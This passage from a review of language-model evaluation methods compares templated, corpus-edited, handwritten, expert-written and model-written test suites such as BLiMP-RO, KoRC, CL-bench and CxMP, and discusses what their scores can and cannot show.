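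By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues had predicted that the 14 templated benchmarks would be more saturated than the other 46, but found no significant difference (p = 0.10). Templating also had no reliable effect in a joint analysis that included benchmark age and test size. With only 14 templated benchmarks, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

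The index might understate how saturated templated tests are. With the same scores but 50,000 items, Math-500 would have an S of 0.42 and count as only moderately saturated. A program can generate that many items in minutes, but items from the same templates add little independent information about the models.

The study also applied "templated" to any benchmark whose prompts follow a fixed structure, and its 60 benchmarks include neither BLiMP nor HANS. More importantly, saturation concerns how well a test separates the best models. A templated test could keep separating them and still rank them differently than natural text would, or it could saturate quickly because models had mastered the ability.

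### What a diagnostic score supports

Designers of diagnostic suites can reply that most of this evidence is irrelevant to their purpose. They want to test whether a model can use a certain piece of knowledge, or whether it does so under known conditions, and for that they need control more than resemblance to real text. The GLUE paper warns against reading its diagnostic set as a measure of performance in applications. Even de Vries and colleagues, who argue for realistic data, accept that artificial tasks can help researchers develop new ideas. They object to pursuing small improvements on such tasks, because nobody knows whether a gain of a point or two will benefit any user.

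The reply is sound but incomplete, because what we can infer about natural text from a score depends on whether the model failed or succeeded and on which features of that text the template leaves out.

Dankers and colleagues argue that a system has a real problem if it fails to translate each part of their synthetic sentences independently, because these sentences give it every opportunity to do so. Their results support this. When the neighbouring sentence changed, the best-trained system altered 18% of its translations of synthetic sentences and 53% of its translations of natural ones. The failure was more common in natural sentences, which contain difficulties that the templates had removed.

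The argument fails when a template removes context that would help the system. A researcher who saw "look the other way" translated literally in a templated sentence might conclude that the system couldn't translate the idiom, when a normal context would often have led to the right translation. Unfamiliar content has a similar effect. A model that fails KITMUS items about "ehemting smorbtly" may handle facts stated in plain words. Before generalising from a failure on odd text, a researcher needs a control item that is just as odd but doesn't require the ability under test. If the model also fails the control, the oddness is enough to explain the original failure.

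Consistent failure on fair test items is enough to refute a general claim. If a developer says that a system understands the passive, then consistent mistakes on "The doctor was paid by the actor" show that it doesn't, even if people rarely write about doctors and actors. But the failure rate on the suite doesn't measure how often users will notice the problem. BERT failed 84.8% of CheckList's templated items like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." If BERT failed at the same rate on natural text, its accuracy on reviews would drop by about 0.4 points if one review in 200 depended on such a sentence, and by about 4 points if one in 20 did. Finding out which figure is closer requires counting such sentences in real reviews. Even a rare error may matter a great deal if a single mistake can do serious harm, such as missing a "no" in a medical record.

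Success on easy text supports weaker conclusions than failure does. If the designer has removed the surface cues, success shows that the model has the ability in some form, so errors elsewhere can't be explained simply by its absence. It doesn't show that the model can still apply the ability to longer sentences, rarer words or a second phenomenon in the same clause. When one noun changed in the neighbouring sentence, the system with the most training data kept its translations stable for 92% of synthetic sentences but only 72% of natural ones.

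A model that answers questions about an invented country must have used the text, so its success can be more impressive than success on natural text. But it doesn't show that the same model would follow a passage about France instead of its memory.

Some claims therefore always need evidence from outside the suite, such as estimates of how often a model will make a certain error in use, advice on which of two models to choose, and statements that a model will treat people fairly when it writes stories or letters. Kearns makes the underlying point about benchmarks in general, that people care whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular mathematics test. Several different tests of one ability are better evidence than a single test, unless they all just reflect the size of the model.

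Gevers and Daelemans propose a standard for such claims. Scores on a test should predict results on outside tasks that call for the same ability in other contexts and formats, and do so better than general measures of model quality. Few suites have met this standard, partly because hardly anyone has tested them against it. The outside tasks also have to be close to the intended use. Diddee and colleagues found that some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom at choosing the right continuation of a text on the same subject.

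Natural language inference has no natural text to serve as a standard, so outside evidence has to come from a task that depends on whether one statement follows from another, such as checking a summary against its source article. If a model with a high score on HANS accepted summaries that confused who had paid whom, the score would still correctly describe how it handles the templated sentences about lawyers and actors.

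## Building controlled tests from real or expert-written text

Test designers can also start from existing text and add control afterwards. Tighidet and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in Wikipedia introductions, and Dankers and colleagues put real phrases into translation templates. Other designers edit single sentences or search for passages that happen to contain a difficulty. If no suitable text exists, they ask experts or language models to write it.

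### Editing sentences from a corpus

A treebank is a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked the grammar, for example which noun is the subject of which verb. A program can use these annotations to turn an ordinary sentence into an ungrammatical one. SLING, a Chinese suite, and RuBLiMP, a Russian one, consist of edited sentences from treebanks or other corpora. MultiBLiMP has agreement pairs for 101 languages, made from the Universal Dependencies treebanks and the tables of word forms in the UniMorph database.

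Suppose a treebank contains the sentence "The reports that the ministry commissioned last year were never published." The annotation marks "reports" as the subject of "were". The program looks up the verb's singular past form, "was", and writes "The reports that the ministry commissioned last year was never published." As with BLiMP's pairs, a model should give the correct sentence the higher probability.

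The vocabulary is realistic because a person chose it, and the two singular nouns between subject and verb make the item harder, though no one planned it. But the designer doesn't control how many such nouns an item contains, how long it is or how rare its words are. To compare short and long distances between subject and verb, researchers have to sort the finished items and may not find enough of each.

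Some edits meant to make a sentence ungrammatical leave it correct. Changing "was" to "were" in "The sheep was in the barn" gives another correct sentence, and "The team were late" is normal in British English. A template designer can leave "sheep" and "team" out of the slot pool, but a corpus supplies nouns that nobody has listed, so the results need automatic filters and human checks. For RuBLiMP, linguistics students judged whether pairs isolate the intended contrast. *BLiMP-RO* notes that no native speakers have validated MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs.

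A model's training data may also include the original sentence but probably not the edited one. The model could then prefer the original from memory, which can only raise its score because the original is always the right answer. One possible control is to make the same harmless change to both sentences, such as replacing "last year" with "last month". If the score then drops sharply, memory probably contributed to the earlier score.

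A program can edit only the constructions that a treebank marks and contains often enough. MultiBLiMP's 2,056 Romanian pairs all concern agreement. They don't test the word "pe", for example, which Romanian puts before some direct objects, depending partly on whether the object is animate. Someone has to write the sentences to cover such constructions.

### Small handwritten sets

BLiMP-NL, the Dutch suite, balances quality and quantity with ten handwritten and 90 semi-automatic pairs per paradigm. The project also collected acceptability ratings, as in the LI-Adger dataset, and kept them separate from the question of whether people agree with the labels.

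The Romanian suite *BLiMP-RO* also began with about ten handwritten pairs for each of its 50 phenomena. In five experiments, 260 native speakers, most of them students, chose the more natural sentence of each pair. Between 50 and 56 people judged each pair, whereas people checked only a small sample of BLiMP's pairs. When one sentence was meant to be ungrammatical, people chose the other in 96% of their answers. A majority did so for 487 of the 488 items.

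These figures leave out 20 of the 528 items participants saw. The researchers later found flaws in 13 items, such as a second error in one sentence, so even linguists writing by hand got about one item in forty wrong.

The high agreement also doesn't prove that the rejected sentences are ungrammatical. On the suite's 20 items in which both sentences are grammatical and one merely sounds better, people still chose the expected sentence 97.1% of the time. A forced choice can't distinguish an error from a clumsy phrase, but ratings like those for BLiMP-NL can.

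Handwritten and edited pairs often differ in length, which BLiMP's templates prevent. The Romanian researchers therefore scored the models with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P₁(sentence)) / number of tokens

P₁ is the probability the sentence would have if each word's probability depended only on how common the word is. Suppose a correct sentence has seven tokens, a log probability of −33 and a log P₁ of −56, while the incorrect one lacks a word and has six tokens, a log probability of −30 and a log P₁ of −48. The incorrect sentence has the higher probability, but the correct one has the higher SLOR, at 23 / 7 ≈ 3.3 against 18 / 6 = 3.0.

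### Selecting passages with ambiguous pronouns

Designers can also leave natural text unedited and control only which passages enter the test. GAP, a coreference dataset from 2018, consists of Wikipedia passages with two people's names and a pronoun that could refer to either. Both names are of the same gender, so "he" or "she" doesn't reveal the answer, and human annotators decided whom the pronoun refers to. The designers also included equal numbers of feminine and masculine pronouns, so researchers can compare a system's accuracy on the two. This comparison is hard on an ordinary sample of Wikipedia because Wikipedia has more text about men.

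KnowRef (2019) has more than 8,000 passages in which neither gender nor number reveals which person a pronoun refers to. It also switches the two names within a passage to expose systems that keep choosing the same name after the switch.

Selection and switching remove some surface cues, but they can't control where the needed knowledge comes from. In one GAP passage, the curler Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to Kitami, where "she" had spent her junior days. A model could link "she" to Fujisawa by inferring that a person moves back to a place where she has lived before, or by choosing the subject of the sentence, which is often right. It could also do so by recalling where Fujisawa grew up, since she is a real person and Wikipedia is a standard part of training data.

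All three routes lead to the same answer, and the designer can't remove a fact from the model's memory to see which route the model took. Replacing the curlers with invented people would block the last route, but nobody would know which general facts a passage requires, because its writer wasn't trying to test any. KITMUS avoids this problem because its designers chose both facts that each item requires.

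### Questions that need a document and background knowledge

*KORC* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pairs real Wikipedia passages with controlled questions. The researchers link each passage to Wikidata and look for a chain of facts that starts in the passage and ends outside it. For example, one passage describes a television station broadcasting from Paris, France. The researchers replace "France" with "a country" and ask for that country's official language. A reader has to identify the country from the passage and then recall its official language.

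Hiding the name forces the reader to use the passage, and the researchers discard any chain whose answer appears in the passage. They don't control the other clues there, or whether a model ever learned the background fact. A model that answers wrongly may therefore have failed to recognise France, or may not have known the fact about France. KITMUS's parameters-only variant has the same ambiguity.

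KoRC comes in three versions, in which templates, people or a version of GPT-3 supplied the wording. For a question about France's head of government, the three wrote:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Template | The head of government of [a country] is who? |
| Human | Who have the executive power of the country? |
| GPT-3 | Who holds the highest office in the executive power of a country? |

Only the template version, though stiff, clearly identifies the intended person. France's head of government is the prime minister, and the expected answers to a similar human-written question include the former prime ministers Bernard Cazeneuve and Jean-Marc Ayrault. Many readers would name the president if asked the more natural question of who has the highest executive power in France, but the answer key is the same for both wordings.

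Yao and colleagues compared the variety of the human, template and GPT-3 versions by looking at the first three words of each question. The human questions varied most and GPT-3's least, even though each relation, such as "head of government", had only one to four templates. Using a language model therefore does not automatically make questions more varied, at least in their first few words, though GPT-3 did occasionally produce something new.

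The best system scored 68.3% on human-written questions whose underlying fact had also appeared in the training questions, and 30.0% on the others. These are F1 scores with a penalty for giving too many or too few answers, so a system that lists four people when two are correct loses half its score. The gap suggests that much of the higher score came from practice with the same facts. Training on GPT-3's questions helped moderately with the human-written ones, so some learning transferred despite the difference in wording. The systems date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

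*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines real documents with templated questions on a much larger scale. One question asks which companies in a collection of financial reports have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. Three language models extract the figures from each report, and the researchers keep a value only if a clear majority of the extractions agree on it. They put the values into a table, translate the question into a database query, and run the query to get the answer. A language model also rewords the questions for variety.

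Lu and colleagues describe these answers as fully accurate, but a language model translates the questions into queries, and the database will compute an exact answer even if the query is wrong. Their manual check covered the extracted figures, which proved very reliable. Memory is less of a concern than in GAP, because even a model that has read some of the reports is unlikely to have memorised a comparison across all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80% of the questions correctly with up to 128,000 tokens of reports and 51% with up to a million. Length clearly matters here, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the reasoning without control over the question.

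### CL-bench and knowledge that models lack

Experts can write whole documents that are as realistic as professional text and as novel as fiction. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench this way. It has 500 contexts, such as manuals, legal codes and sets of experimental data, and 1,899 tasks based on them. In one task, a user of a drone delivery system demands a command that skips the safety checks. The documentation contains no such command, so the model has to refuse and write a permitted sequence instead. Gemini 3 Pro refused correctly but left out the mandatory request for airspace.

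The experts secured novelty in three ways:

- They invented material, for example the complete legal system of a fictional country.
- They altered real material, for example by changing a historical event or a scientific definition.
- They used very specialised or recent material, such as the manual of a new product.

To check the result, Dou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 of the tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9%. This shows that the tasks depend on the contexts, but it is weaker evidence that the facts are new. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, which average 16.6 per task. Without the context, a model has no information about which headings a report needs, so it will fail even if it gets every fact right. One criterion requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, which a model could well have learned in training.

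With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks in results published in February 2026, the best score among ten models, which averaged 17.2%. There is no human score for comparison, because the experts who wrote a context already know the answers and other people may lack the necessary training. A language model grades the answers, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts found more than 90% of them correct. Even a few errors matter when scores are this low. If one verdict in ten were wrong, a model that solved 20% of the tasks would appear to solve 26%.

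In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what the low scores mean. In their tests, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. By their classification, at least 55% of the criteria concern local rules, such as the order of steps or the exact wording of a warning, and only 23% clearly concern facts. When GPT-5.1 failed a task by a single criterion, that criterion concerned a local rule in three quarters of cases.

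On CL-bench, a model can learn nearly everything in an invented legal code and still fail the task because it forgot a prescribed label. The benchmark measures whether a model can do a whole job from unfamiliar documents, which is closer to professional work than a KITMUS item is. It is much less informative about whether the model can use a new fact, because each task also tests reading long documents and following instructions. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of tasks on laws and regulations but 16.8% of those that require finding patterns in observational data. To measure the effect of novelty, the experts would also have had to write matching contexts with familiar content, as in SynthWorlds.

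In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14% by having it list the rules in the context before answering, then check its answer against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1 is now several generations old. Researchers have tested newer models on a sister benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses material such as group chats, bank statements and game logs.

When that benchmark appeared in April 2026, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on it in October, including Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Luna. The four models solved an average of 14.6% when they answered directly and 21.0% with a method that first lists what the user needs. In one task, a user says early on that they aren't comfortable with chess notation and later asks which moves they should have played. All four models answered in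 chess notation. They could surely have described the moves in words, so they didn't fail for lack of chess knowledge.

CL-bench took about 20 hours of expert work per context, or 10,000 hours in total. It is also debatable whether the contexts count as real text, because experts wrote them for a test. Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, the page for one of its language models, does state that the company built both benchmarks from its own business scenarios. The same page advertises the model's progress in context learning, so Tencent is competing on a test it designed.

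### Letting a language model write the sentences

Language models can write sentences far more cheaply than experts can. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand what a grammatical construction adds to the meaning of its words. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder, so a model should assign that statement a higher probability than its reverse. Oba and Sugawara wrote templates for nine constructions and had GPT-5 fill the slots with words that suit the context. They then filtered the sentences, paired them with right and wrong statements, and inspected the results by hand. This produced 43,000 pairs.

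The template still fixes the construction and the answer, so this design keeps more control than free paraphrasing. Oba and Sugawara also swapped the two people and used several kinds of names, including artificial ones such as "Name B", to detect a preference for a particular name or position. Three people judged each of 896 items, and the majority agreed with the template's answer on 96.65% of them.

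Some templates are still ambiguous. In the answer key for "N1 ran into N2", the first person moved towards the second. But most English speakers would take "Mary ran into John" to mean that they met by chance, in which case John may have been moving too.

The habits of the model that writes such a test can shape it in ways that are hard to see. GPT-5 favors natural-sounding words, so the test may lack the unusual combinations that would reveal a weakness. If a model also filters the sentences, it may reject good ones because it misinterprets them, which removes items that this model would have failed. CxMP also uses GPT-5 as the approximate upper limit for the other models. GPT-5 did well on most constructions, while open models with 70 billion parameters struggled with some, but part of its lead could come from judging its own sentences. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers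 had to score GPT-5 by its answers to prompts and the other models by their probabilities.

*BLiMP-RO* allows a rare comparison between human-written and model-written test pairs. After the handwritten pairs were made, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 6,000 more for the same 50 phenomena, and human annotators accepted 5,942. The paper also tests the same models on MultiBLiMP's treebank sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent.

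| Model | Handwritten | Written by Claude | Edited from treebanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERT (Romanian) | 92 | 95 | 98 |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian) | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| EuroLLM (multilingual) | 82 | 91 | 96 |
| Salamandra (multilingual) | 82 | 90 | 94 |
| GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words | 77 | 74 | 71 |
| GPT-2, trained on 10 million words | 73 | 72 | 68 |

The treebank pairs cover only agreement, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. But the handwritten pairs and Claude's cover the same phenomena, and the two multilingual models did 8 or 9 points better on Claude's. Human review can't explain this difference, since it removed only 1% of the pairs. Claude's sentences may resemble the large amounts of text these models were trained on. That would fit the results of the two small models, which were trained on captions of children's videos and did slightly worse on Claude's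 sentences than on the handwritten ones.

Whatever the cause, the choice of writer changes the conclusion about EuroLLM, which trails RoGPT2 by 8 points on the handwritten pairs but by only 3 on Claude's. The annotators had approved nearly every sentence Claude wrote. Judging the sentences one by one could not have revealed the difference, which was visible only because the suite also included a few hundred handwritten pairs.
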